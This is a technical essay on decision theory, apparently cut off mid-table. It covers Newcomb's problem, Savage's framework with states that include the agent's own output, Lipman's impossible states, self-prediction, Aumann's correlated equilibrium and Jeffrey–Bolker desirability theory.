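| Contract | A returns one-box, full | A returns one-box, empty | A returns two-box, full | A returns two-box, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 gift for one-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 fine for two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

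The gift contract yields exactly the amounts in the row for taking both boxes, and the fine contract yields those in the row for taking one. The gift contract pays $1,000 more in every state, so any agent that wants money prefers it, including a committed one-boxer, who collects the gift by one-boxing. This preference is real and easy to observe, but it does not vindicate two-boxing, because it is only a preference for gifts over fines.

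The payments also cancel the extra $1,000 for taking both boxes, which makes Newcomb's problem hard. Under either contract, the agent's money depends only on whether the opaque box is full. A causal decision theorist is then indifferent between one box and two, while an evidential decision theorist still takes one. A predictor that knows about the contract may also predict differently, and a bet on one's own choice can change that choice. So even if we learn how the agent ranks the contracts, that ranking applies to a different problem from Newcomb's.

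If the agent chooses the contract, the contradictions return. A's output now includes "gift" or "fine" as well as one box or two, which makes four possible outputs. With the two possible contents of the box, there are eight states and 4⁸ = 65,536 acts, and again only one act is coherent. The third party could avoid this by imposing a contract, but then nothing the agent does would show which contract it prefers.

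Finally, this approach works only for consequences that someone else can supply. A third party can add $1,000 to the agent's winnings, but can't give a widower his wife back.

### A contract that contradicts itself

Schipper compares incoherent acts to badly written contracts, and the comparison works even if no third party guarantees every promised payment. Suppose the agent signs a contract that promises $1,001,000 if A returns one-box and the box is full, but another clause gives the agent only what it takes from the boxes. If that state occurs, the agent has $1,000,000, and whether it is owed the other $1,000 is in dispute.

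Suppose the agent expects a court to enforce the promised amount with probability r, and otherwise to enforce the clause about the boxes. In that state the contract is worth $1,000,000 + $1,000r, ignoring legal fees. This is a sensible way to value a contract, but the agent is weighing two possible rulings, neither of which requires A to return anything other than one-box.

We can write a contract like this for each row of the own-output table. If r = 1, the court always enforces the promised amounts, so the contracts are equivalent to the gift and the fine. If r = 0, the court always enforces the clause about the boxes, so both contracts are equivalent to "do whatever A returns". The agent is then indifferent between them, even though one promises $1,000 more in every state. Its ranking of the contracts therefore depends on its beliefs about the courts, which have nothing to do with Newcomb's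 problem.

### Choices that nobody could observe

If a preference is just a disposition to choose, it is hard to say what it could mean to prefer one act to another when nobody can offer either. Schipper thinks decision theorists' silence about incoherent acts shows that their theory relies less on observable choice than they often claim. He cites Gul and Pesendorfer's 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics" as an example of theorists making that claim.

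The number of comparisons an experimenter can observe depends on the problem. Some economists, including Gilboa, have argued that in the firm example an experimenter can observe only one, between owning the firm and not owning it. Schipper replies that an experimenter could offer any of the four coherent acts, which makes six comparisons. In Newcomb's problem, a helper who could see into the opaque box could also set up six comparisons if the states are just "full" and "empty", but could set up none if they are own-output states.

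Even when the agent is an algorithm, we can't get around this by giving A a new input that describes a choice between two contradictory acts. Anyone with the code could check what A returns, but A would only be choosing between descriptions, because the experimenter can't deliver either act. If we tell A truthfully that neither act will happen, it has no reason to return one rather than the other. If we falsely promise to deliver them, A might interpret the promise as a side payment or a malfunction, and we couldn't tell which from its answer.

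Savage's theory needs the agent's preference between the one-boxing row and the two-boxing row, and an experimenter cannot learn it by watching A take one box in Newcomb's problem itself. An agent might prefer any list with more money in every column and still take one box, because it doubts that two-boxing would pay the amounts in the higher list.

### Betting on mathematics

Besides acts that contradict a state, an agent that has not yet worked out its own output faces states that are impossible in themselves. Savage did worry about something similar in "Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability" (1967), which considers a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, a person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

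Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, quotes Savage asking whether the theory could work without this demand for perfect logic, or whether removing it would lead to paradox. Savage suspected it would but could not prove it.

Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and a box. A blackboard says that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and that it contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, every consistent state has $200 in the box. In Savage's theory, the box is then the same act as a sure $200, so a rational person must take it. But most people don't know the digit and might reasonably take the $100.

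To represent their uncertainty, we need a state in which the digit is 1. This is an *impossible world*, which *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes as one that does not obey the usual laws of logic. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1975 that anyone who models knowledge with states must either include such worlds or assume that people know everything that follows from what they know.

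Lipman gives three reasons not to add every impossible state to Savage's theory. One is that it creates many more acts to compare, which is a strange way to model people with limited reasoning. If someone can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each could have any value, we need at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible. An act then becomes a list of 100,000 amounts instead of a single amount.

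Lipman also asks what could justify including a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. We can consistently describe a state in which it rains today, even if it doesn't rain, but not one in which multiplication works as usual and 200 × 1 is something else. Finally, Savage's theory relies on preferences given that some event has occurred, and these may make no sense with impossible states. For example, Lipman doubts that we should expect sensible preferences from someone who must choose among three envelopes after learning that *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

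### Lipman's construction

Lipman starts with only the possible states and uses the agent's preferences to work out which impossible ones to add. For example, suppose program A returns one-box and program B returns two-box. The agent doesn't know which program it is running. It can work out what B returns, but not what A returns.

The construction begins with a set of statements, here "the code is A", "the code is B", "the code returns one-box" and "the code returns two-box". The modeler specifies which sets of statements are consistent, and the largest consistent sets are the possible states. There are two here. In s₁ the code is A and returns one-box, and in s₂ the code is B and returns two-box. An act assigns an amount of money to each state, x₁ to s₁ and x₂ to s₂.

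Savage begins with one preference ranking of acts, but Lipman gives the agent a separate ranking for each consistent set of statements it might be told. Each ranking describes the agent's preferences after it has done whatever thinking it will do. Suppose the agent values an act at x₁ if it learns that the code is A and returns one-box. If it learns only that the code is A, it values the act at ½x₁ + ½x₂, because it can't tell what A returns.

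These two pieces of information are logically equivalent, since both leave s₁ as the only possible state. Lipman says that an agent *recognizes* an equivalence if it ranks acts the same way given either piece of information. This agent does not recognize the equivalence, so the modeler has to add a state that separates them.

Let I be a set of statements, and let S*(I) be all the states, possible or impossible, in which every statement in I is true. The modeler must add impossible states so that

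S*(I) = S*(I′) if and only if the agent recognizes I and I′ as equivalent.

It is enough to add one state, z, in which "the code is A" is true and the other three statements are false. Learning that the code is A then leaves both s₁ and z, while learning that the code is A and returns one-box leaves only s₁.

The original acts don't assign anything to z, so the modeler extends them with a function h. This function leaves each act unchanged in the possible states and gives it some consequence in each impossible one. The agent's preferences then fit an expected-utility formula on the larger set of states:

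f ≽ g given I if and only if E[u(h(f)) | S*(I)] ≥ E[u(h(g)) | S*(I)].

In the example, let h give each act the amount x₂ in z, and let s₁ and z be equally probable. When the agent learns that the code is A, an act's expected value is ½x₁ + ½x₂, as required.

Lipman's theorem gives the conditions under which such a representation exists. The agent's ranking given each piece of information must be representable by numbers, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts given that information. The agent's view of what is informative must also be consistent. Say that I *conveys* I′ if the agent recognizes I as equivalent to I′, or to I and I′ together. Consistency means that conveying is transitive, and that I conveys I′ exactly when it conveys each statement in I′.

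These conditions are necessary, and they are also sufficient if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the set of statements includes a contradiction. The second is that, once the agent has identified the state, its preferences depend only on the utility of each act's consequence in that state, where the utility scale has no gaps and there is no best or worst consequence. The theorem doesn't require the sure-thing principle.

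The resulting theory assigns ordinary probabilities and utilities to agents that miss some logical consequences, without requiring them to rank acts defined on impossible states. The consistency condition excludes some realistic agents, though. With an hour to think, an agent might be able to infer I′ from I, or I″ from I′, but not I″ from I. Conveying is not transitive for this agent, so Lipman's theory doesn't cover it. Lipman also admits that an observer may not be able to see enough of an agent's rankings to test the theory.

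### What an act yields in an impossible state

Lipman's function h says what each act yields in the impossible states, and he acknowledges that the theory places no restriction on it. In the example, we could give s₁ probability 0.9 and z probability 0.1 once the agent learns that the code is A, and let h give an act the amount 5x₂ − 4x₁ in z. Its expected value is then

0.9x₁ + 0.1(5x₂ − 4x₁) = ½x₁ + ½x₂,

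which is the same as before. An act that pays nothing in s₁ and $100 in s₂ now pays $500 in z instead of $100, and z is much less probable, but the agent's preferences have not changed. They therefore don't tell us what the agent thinks the act would yield in z.

The theory doesn't settle what two-boxing yields in the state "A returns one-box, full" either. If A returns one-box, this state may be possible. But Lipman, like Savage, has the agent rank every function on the possible states, so the modeler must already have decided what two-boxing pays there. If A returns two-box, the state is impossible and h must supply the amount, but no axiom favors $1,001,000 over $1,000. Lipman's framework allows impossible states, but it takes the consequences of counterpossible acts as given or leaves them open.

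The theory also describes the agent from outside. Some people object that an agent with limited reasoning could not carry out such a complicated calculation. Lipman replies that the agent doesn't have to, because the calculation is only our representation of whatever the agent manages to do. This reply is fair if we want to predict an agent's behavior. But an agent still deciding between one box and two needs a reason to prefer one option, and it can't get that reason from a representation of preferences it hasn't formed yet.

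In *Impossible states at work*, Cozic (2005) includes the consequences of each option in the state. His example is someone buying insurance who knows the formulas for the payoffs but can't work out the exact amounts. An extended state combines an ordinary state with a list of what every option yields in it, and the extended state is impossible if any entry on the list is wrong. The agent can then apply an ordinary decision rule, such as choosing the option whose worst consequence is best.

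Suppose the ordinary state is "A returns one-box, full" and the agent considers two lists. Both give $1,000,000 for one-boxing, but one gives $1,001,000 for two-boxing and the other gives $1,000. Under the worst-case rule, the agent takes one box because two-boxing might yield only $1,000. If it rules out the list with $1,000, it takes both boxes. To say which list is wrong, Cozic needs to know what two-boxing yields in this state, and causal decision theorists and their opponents disagree about that.

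Thinking longer does not help. Cozic represents a deduction as the removal of impossible states. In one of his examples, an agent gives "it's sunny" probability 3/4 and "it's sunny or windy" only 3/8, because half of its probability is on an impossible state in which "it's sunny" is true and "it's sunny or windy" is false. When the agent realizes that the first statement implies the second, it drops that state, and the probabilities become 1/2 and 3/4. An agent that works out that A returns one-box can likewise drop every state in which A returns two-box, but two-boxing contradicts all the states that remain.

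Lipman suggests that future work could restrict h by treating an act as a function from statements to consequences, much like the clauses of a contract. Two-boxing might have one clause that pays $1,001,000 if the box is full and another that pays $1,000 if the predictor is right. In the state "A returns one-box, full", the box is full and the predictor is right, so both clauses apply and conflict. To decide between them, we would need to know what would have been true if A had returned two-box, which requires a theory of counterpossible conditionals.

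## Predicting and betting on one's own choice

The simplest way to avoid contradictory acts is to leave A's output out of the state. Some philosophers think an agent that is still deciding has no probabilities for its own options, which would give the modeler a good reason to do this.

### Leaving the choice out of the state

Wolfgang Spohn (1977) and Isaac Levi (1989) defended the view that an agent has no probabilities for its own options while it is deciding between them. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, quotes Spohn's remark that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to think people have probabilities for things they control. On this view, if taking one box is entirely up to the agent, it makes no sense for the agent to be either sure or unsure that it will. The agent would also have no use for such a probability,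 since neither the evidential nor the causal formula for expected utility contains the probability of the option itself. The agent can still predict what it will do next week, and other people can predict what it will do now.

Spohn also argued that an agent without probabilities for its options must lack probabilities for anything that depends on them. In Newcomb's problem, the two are related by

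P(full) = P(one-box)·P(full | one-box) + P(two-box)·P(full | two-box).

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, this becomes P(full) = 0.01 + 0.98·P(one-box). An agent that gives probability 0.5 to the box being full must therefore give probability 0.5 to one-boxing. Elliott objects that the equation holds only for agents with coherent probabilities, which most people don't have. But an agent that does have them and trusts the predictor can't avoid assigning a probability to its own choice just by leaving the choice out of the state. It would also have to have no probability for "full", which is the probability Savage's theorem is supposed to supply.

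### A bet that changes the choice

Another argument for the view is that Savage's betting test, which stakes prizes on an event, works only if the stakes don't affect the event.

Suppose a causal decision theorist plans to take both boxes. After the predictor has filled the opaque box, someone unexpectedly offers the agent a ticket that pays $5,000 if it takes only one. One-boxing costs the agent the $1,000 in the clear box, so with the ticket it would one-box and gain $4,000 overall. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,000 for the ticket. If we read that price as a belief, the agent thinks it will one-box with probability 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, although before the offer it was sure that it wouldn't.

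| Prize for one-boxing | Most the agent would pay | Apparent probability of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| $5,000 | $4,000 | 0.8 |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | 0.99 |

For a prize S above $1,000, the apparent probability is 1 − 1,000/S, which approaches 1 as the prize grows. This violates Savage's P4, under which the size of the prize should make no difference. The agent would also pay the full $5,000 for a ticket that pays $5,000 if it takes both boxes, so its apparent probabilities for the two options add up to 1.8.

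These prices measure what it costs the agent to change its plan. They don't show that the agent has no belief about what it will do, unless we define a belief as a betting price. A bystander who knows the agent well could buy the same tickets in secret, and the bystander's price would reflect an ordinary prediction. If the agent has all of the bystander's evidence, we need another reason to deny that it can share the bystander's opinion.

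### Agents that predict themselves

Elliott thinks people clearly have opinions about what they will choose. He knows that he usually picks a drink with caffeine, so he can be confident that he will do so again, even while he is choosing. He accepts for the sake of argument that this confidence plays no role in the decision, but denies that this shows he lacks it. Savage's theory also gives no role to how much an agent would like an event to occur, yet people still have preferences about events they can't control.

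Elliott also points out an odd consequence of the view. Today he is confident that he will choose coffee tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If Levi and Spohn are right, his confidence disappears while he chooses and then comes back. Conditioning on new evidence, the standard rule for revising probabilities, doesn't allow a probability to disappear. Elliott mentions a compromise suggested by Wlodek Rabinowicz, that people have these probabilities as observers of themselves but can't use them as deliberators.

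In some problems, though, a deliberator seems to need probabilities for their own acts. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) discusses an example by Andy Egan in which you can shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Seventy percent of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

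If you think you have the lesion with probability 0.3, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which favors shooting. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the more confident you are that you will shoot, the more confident you should be that you would miss. Once you are sure you will shoot, the expected utility of shooting is −5. Joyce concludes that you should not act on the figure of 4, because it ignores the evidence your own inclination gives you about the lesion. Instead, you should keep revising your beliefs until the lesion has probability 0.5 and the two options are equally good. If the probability of the lesion given each choice stays the same, this happens when you think you will shoot with probability 0.6.

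Joyce treats these probabilities as predictions while you deliberate. As a concession to the other side, he reads them as the strength of your motives for each option once you reach the balance point.

An algorithm, too, might use a record of its outputs on similar problems to judge one-boxing 90% likely before it has finished computing what it returns. This is uncertainty about mathematics, which Savage's theory already has trouble with, but it isn't obviously more absurd than uncertainty about a digit of π.

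### What Savage's theorem implies about self-prediction

Savage's theory assigns no probabilities to acts, which some supporters of Levi and Spohn count as an advantage. Elliott explains that it assigns none because Savage's probability function P covers only sets of states. In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" are each compatible with taking one box and with taking two, so no set of these states amounts to "the agent takes one box". No set of them amounts to "the agent gets $1,000,000" either.

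The agent may still have these probabilities even though the theorem does not supply them. Suppose its preferences give "full" a probability of 1/2. Its ranking of Savage acts is the same whether it expects to one-box with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Elliott therefore regards P as at best a partial description of what an agent believes. An agent could satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have incoherent beliefs about its own choices. This matters for a well-known argument that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability because Savage's theorem represents them that way.

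Elliott shows that the gap affects any theory, not just Savage's, that treats acts as functions from states to consequences, if at least one state leaves open whether the agent performs some act. Closing the gap would require every state to settle what the agent does, but Elliott says we could then no longer meaningfully compare what different acts yield in the same state. Own-output states have this problem because they settle what the agent does.

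### Aumann's players

Game theorists have used such states since the 1980s. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, models a game with a finite set of states. Each state specifies everything any player might be uncertain about, including every player's action. The players share initial probabilities but may have different information. Let Pᵢ(ω) be the set of states that player i can't rule out when the true state is ω. Player i always knows its own action, so its action is the same in every state in Pᵢ(ω).

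Write sᵢ for player i's action, s₋ᵢ for the actions of the others and hᵢ for player i's payoff. Aumann calls player i rational at ω if, for every action a that i could take,

E[hᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | Pᵢ(ω)] ≥ E[hᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) | Pᵢ(ω)].

The left side is what the player expects from the action recorded in the state. The right side is what it would expect from a if the other players' actions stayed the same. If a is not the recorded action, every state in Pᵢ(ω) rules it out, so the player is comparing an act that is consistent with those states to one that contradicts them.

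One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each cell except the crash. A row driver who swerves thinks the other driver is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and so expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Going straight would yield an expected (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so swerving is rational. A row driver who goes straight knows that the other swerves, and gets 7 instead of 6. The same reasoning applies to the column driver. The comparison between 4 and 3.5 depends on the payoff of the crash, which does not happen in any state.

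Aumann argues that players remain free even though the state specifies their actions, a point he expects readers to question. He says the model describes the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose, and the state includes a player's action only because the *other* players are uncertain about it. According to Aumann, a player conditions on whatever information led it to its choice and doesn't treat the choice itself as evidence about the others.

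Aumann proves that if every player is rational in every state, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. We can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and privately suggests to each player their own action. The players are in equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. The proof takes the inequality for each possible piece of information, multiplies it by the probability of that information and adds up the results. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium corresponds to some set of states in which all players are rational. In the example, each driver's expected payoff is 5, more than the 4⅔ each gets in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.

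Richard Jeffrey had introduced a similar test for single agents, called *ratifiability*. An option is ratifiable if it is still best given that the agent has chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise and notes that Aumann's proof relies on the same idea. For options a and b, let U(b | a) = Σₛ P(s | a)·u(b, s), where s ranges over states the agent can't influence. Then a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every b. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has chosen one box expects $990,000 but would expect $991,000 from two, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that has chosen both boxes expects $11,000 and would expect only $10,000 from one. Skyrms shows that an agent that knows it will maximize Savage's expected utility must already be certain that it will two-box. The agent then gives one-boxing probability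 zero, so P(s | one-box) is undefined and one-boxing has no evidential expected utility. In Egan's shooting example, neither option is ratifiable at the initial probabilities.

### Can a player deviate alone?

Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, objects that no player in Aumann's model can change its action while the others keep theirs. Suppose that Player 1 chooses 3 and Player 2 chooses 2 in a state that both think possible. To check that 3 is best, Player 1 imagines choosing 4 while Player 2 still chooses 2. But Frahm takes the model to imply that each player's action, given its information, determines what the other does. If Player 2 chooses 2, then Player 1 chooses 3, so Player 1 can switch to 4 only if Player 2 switches too. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, likewise concludes that players cannot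 know each other's strategies and also choose independently.

Frahm's result holds whenever the players agree about which events have positive probability, as they do when they share a prior. He illustrates it with two prisoners. Each serves one year if both deny the crime and four if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five. When each prisoner assigns probability zero to the events on which the other acts, Frahm lets them choose independently, and both confess. When they share a prior, their choices are linked. If the link makes their choices match, both deny. If it makes their choices differ, no outcome is best for both.

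In Aumann's model, a state records only what the players do. The fact that they choose 3 and 2 does not imply that Player 2 would have chosen differently if Player 1 had chosen 4. Frahm's link between the players is therefore an extra assumption. But so is Aumann's assumption that the others' actions would have stayed the same, since no state describes a deviation. For two strangers in separate rooms, Aumann's assumption is more natural.

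### Playing against an exact copy

It is much less natural when the other player is an exact copy. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's table, and because the copies always choose alike, the only two states are "both cooperate" and "both defect".

Aumann's inequality fails in the first state, where it requires $1,000,000 ≥ $1,001,000, and holds in the second, where it requires $1,000 ≥ $0. Players who are rational in every state must therefore both defect, and each gets $999,000 less than if both had cooperated.

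A player would get the $1,001,000 if it defected and its copy cooperated, which is mathematically impossible. If we instead keep the copies' actions the same, a player that deviates from cooperation gets $1,000 and one that deviates from defection gets $1,000,000, so cooperation passes the test and defection fails it.

Aumann's outside observer does not help us choose between these calculations, because the observer can predict the players without saying what would happen if one of them acted differently. An observer who knows that the players are copies is unsure which of the two states is true, but is certain that the actions match. *Can you control the past?* describes a similar case with two software twins and holds that you can, in some sense, move another person's arm in another room by moving your own. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating here, because it treats the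 copies' output as a single thing.

### When the past and the laws settle the act

People may face a version of this problem too, if the laws of nature are deterministic. You can't causally influence the distant past or the laws, so a causal decision theorist wants to hold both fixed when comparing your options. But as *Decision-making under determinism* points out, the past and the laws together logically determine what you will do. The theorist therefore can't hold both fixed and still vary your choice.

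Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to causal decision theory. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents a version in which you are certain that determinism is true and must either raise your arm or keep it down. Your payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together rule out your raising it. Italics mark the impossible combinations of act and state.

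| Option | Past and laws rule out raising it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | *$10* | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | *−$10* |

Let q be the probability that the past and the laws rule out raising your arm. If your choice makes no difference to q, raising it is worth $11q − $1 and keeping it down is worth $11q − $10, so you should raise it. But you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and certain to win $1 if you don't. Ahmed and Kment conclude that you should keep your arm down, while *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* favors raising it and treats a related case about the laws as more troubling. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) explain in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that, in this related case, the standard theory tells you to deny Newtonian physics however confident you are that it is true.

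Kment proposes that you hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If you are certain of determinism, the facts are compatible with raising your arm only if you do raise it. Assuming compatibility then amounts to assuming that you choose the option, and Kment's rule gives the evidential values, −$1 and $1. If you are certain that the unaffected facts leave both options open, the rule gives the causal values. In between, the value of an option a is

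U(a) = w·E(a) + (1 − w)·C(a),

where w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine your choice, given that they are compatible with a. E(a) is the evidential value if they do determine it, and C(a) is the causal value if they don't.

Kment applies this to Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor and an even chance that the box is full. If you are certain that the unaffected facts don't determine your choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you are certain that they do, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Suppose you give determinism probability d and think yourself equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not determinism is true. Then w = d/(2 − d), and one-boxing is better once d exceeds about 0.2%.

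This calculation uses a probability for your own choice, so Levi and Spohn could not accept it. Kment's rule also has an abrupt jump. Under the rule, you should two-box if you are certain that the past gives one of the options a 99.99% chance without determining which you take, but you should one-box if you are certain that the past fully determines your choice. Kment replies that the probabilities you should use also jump at that point, from 0.5 to 0.99 or 0.01. This explains the jump, but someone who found it implausible may still find it so.

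Kment also discusses a rival proposal by Joyce, who holds that you aren't really choosing if the past and the laws determine your act, so you should assume that they don't. Kment's counterexample is a bet on determinism. If determinism is true, betting for it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting for it wins nothing and betting against it wins $1. On Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it to win the $1.

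### When logic settles the act

In the physical case, the option you don't take is still possible in a broader sense, because you take it in some possible world with a slightly different past or slightly different laws. Causal decision theorists usually imagine a small miracle just before the choice. Gallow instead develops an account of counterfactuals on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different. But a philosopher who wants to stick to possible worlds can let either the past or the laws vary.

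If A returns one-box, there is no possible world in which it returns two-box. Kment's proposal therefore also fails for an agent that has a full printout of A. Before you decide whether to raise your arm, you don't know every detail of yesterday's universe, so you can give some probability to each option being compatible with it. An agent that doesn't know which program it is running can do the same, since some programs return one-box and others return two-box. An agent with the printout has nothing left to learn except the result of the calculation. If its probabilities cover only possible worlds, it gives probability zero to the output that A doesn't return, and Kment's rule assigns that option no value. To compare the two options, the agent would have to give some probability to a world in which the mathematics comes out differently.

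## Theories that rank only what the agent thinks possible

Savage's agents have to rank contradictory acts because Savage lets any consequence be paired with any state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this pairing in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His agents rank propositions, such as "I take both boxes" and "the opaque box is full", and never have to rank a self-contradictory one. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966 and 1967.

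### Ranking propositions

Broome reads a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A *Boolean algebra* is a collection of propositions that contains "not X" and "X or Y" whenever it contains X and Y. It includes a necessary truth T, which holds in every world, and a contradiction F, which holds in none. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, preferences cover every proposition in the algebra except F.

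Acts, states and consequences are all propositions in the same algebra. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that how good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown. Bolker's algebra is *atomless*, which means every proposition except F divides into more specific ones in this way. No proposition has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

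The value of a proposition X is its *desirability*,

U(X) = v(X) / P(X).

P is a probability. The function v adds up over propositions that exclude each other, as a probability does, but it can be negative. If X and Y exclude each other, it follows that

U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)],

so the desirability of "X or Y" is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability. If a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with cramp is worth −30, and 5% of swims end in cramp, then the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.

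In Newcomb's problem, suppose that utility equals dollars, the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, and the agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or two.

| Proposition | P | Payoff | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | $1,000,000 | 495,000 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | $0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | $1,001,000 | 5,005 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | $1,000 | 495 |

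One-boxing is worth 495,000/0.5 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 5,500/0.5 = $11,000, the same values the evidential formula gives. The probability of one-boxing cancels out. If it were 0.1, v would be 99,000 for one-boxing, and 99,000/0.1 is again $990,000.

Translating Savage's acts into propositions shows why the table has no impossible cells. Each act on the own-output states becomes the proposition "the agent gets the amount that this act lists for the actual state". For the one-boxing row, this is true exactly when A returns one-box, because the amounts listed for the other two states contradict those states. The one-boxing row therefore becomes "A returns one-box", and the two-boxing row becomes "A returns two-box". The single coherent act becomes T, since the agent always gets what A's output brings. Of the 256 acts, 81 contradict all four states and become F. The other 175 become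 only 15 distinct propositions, all of them consistent.

### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker assumed that the agent can compare any two propositions, that its comparisons are transitive, and that they satisfy a continuity condition. He also added two axioms that are more distinctive.

*Averaging* requires that if X and Y exclude each other and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it ranks "X or Y" equally with both. In the example, T is the same as "one box or both boxes", and its desirability, $500,500, lies between $990,000 and $11,000. Broome notes that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom in other theories, which applies to mixtures with any probabilities. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, propositions keep the probabilities they already have.

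*Impartiality* plays the role of Savage's P4. Suppose a wheel can stop on red or blue. Let X be "one box, full, red" and Y be "one box, full, blue", each worth $1,000,000, and let Z be "one box, empty", worth nothing. If the agent prefers "X or Z" to "Y or Z", it must think red more likely than blue, because X does more than Y to outweigh the chance of an empty box. If it is indifferent, it thinks them equally likely. Impartiality requires the agent to remain indifferent when we replace Z with any other proposition that excludes X and Y. Unlike Savage's test, which involved paying the agent $1,001,000 when the box was empty, this test uses only outcomes that could happen.

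Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the obvious reason for accepting the impartiality axiom already relies on expected utility, which the axiom is supposed to help derive. He adds that Savage's P4 is no better.

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions, there are a P and a v such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if v(X)/P(X) ≥ v(Y)/P(Y).

This doesn't settle how the agent should choose. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework, which represents beliefs and desires, from a rule for choosing. Evidential decision theory adds the rule "choose the option with the highest desirability" to the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, but a causal decision theorist can use the same framework with a different rule. Broome thinks that desirability measures how good a proposition would be if true, and that it is a poor guide to action. His example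 is a government whose public usually predicts its policy. Expanding the money supply raises employment if the public doesn't expect it and causes inflation if the public does. Holding back changes nothing if the public expects it and causes a depression if the public doesn't. Because the public usually predicts the policy, news that the government will hold back is better than news that it will expand, so Jeffrey–Bolker theory ranks holding back higher. Broome agrees with most economists that the government should still expand, because expanding does better whatever the public expects.

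### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism* bases its argument for the framework on the idea that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A model of such an agent should have *richness*, meaning that it includes every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about its own choices. It should also have *austerity*, meaning that it includes only what the agent thinks could really happen.

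Savage's theory is usually neither rich nor austere, since the agent has no probabilities for its own acts and must rank acts it considers impossible. In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that Savage's theory can be rich if we stretch the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". Including the agent's own output in the state is such a stretch. Adding A's output gives the agent beliefs about its own choice, but the share of coherent acts drops from 4 in 16 to 1 in 256. Savage's theory becomes less austere as we make it richer, whereas adding a proposition about the agent to Jeffrey–Bolker theory creates no contradictory acts.

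The post quotes Bolker's objection that theories like Savage's ask people for preferences about "events or lotteries" they feel "cannot occur". Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his own theory was that it doesn't use gambles or any other causal notion. Both had causally impossible gambles in mind, but the objection is at least as strong against acts that contradict mathematics. It also applies beyond Savage's strange acts, because an agent can feel that one of its own options cannot occur.

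### Less definite probabilities

The price of a smaller field of preferences is that they reveal less about beliefs. Bolker showed that if P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X)·(c·U(X) + d) and U′(X) = (a·U(X) + b) / (c·U(X) + d),

provided that ad − bc is positive, c·U(X) + d is positive for every X, and P′(T) = 1. The new probabilities are higher for propositions the agent likes if c is positive, and lower if c is negative.

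In Newcomb's problem, measure utility in millions of dollars and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.4995.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 1 | 0.742 | 0.6669 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
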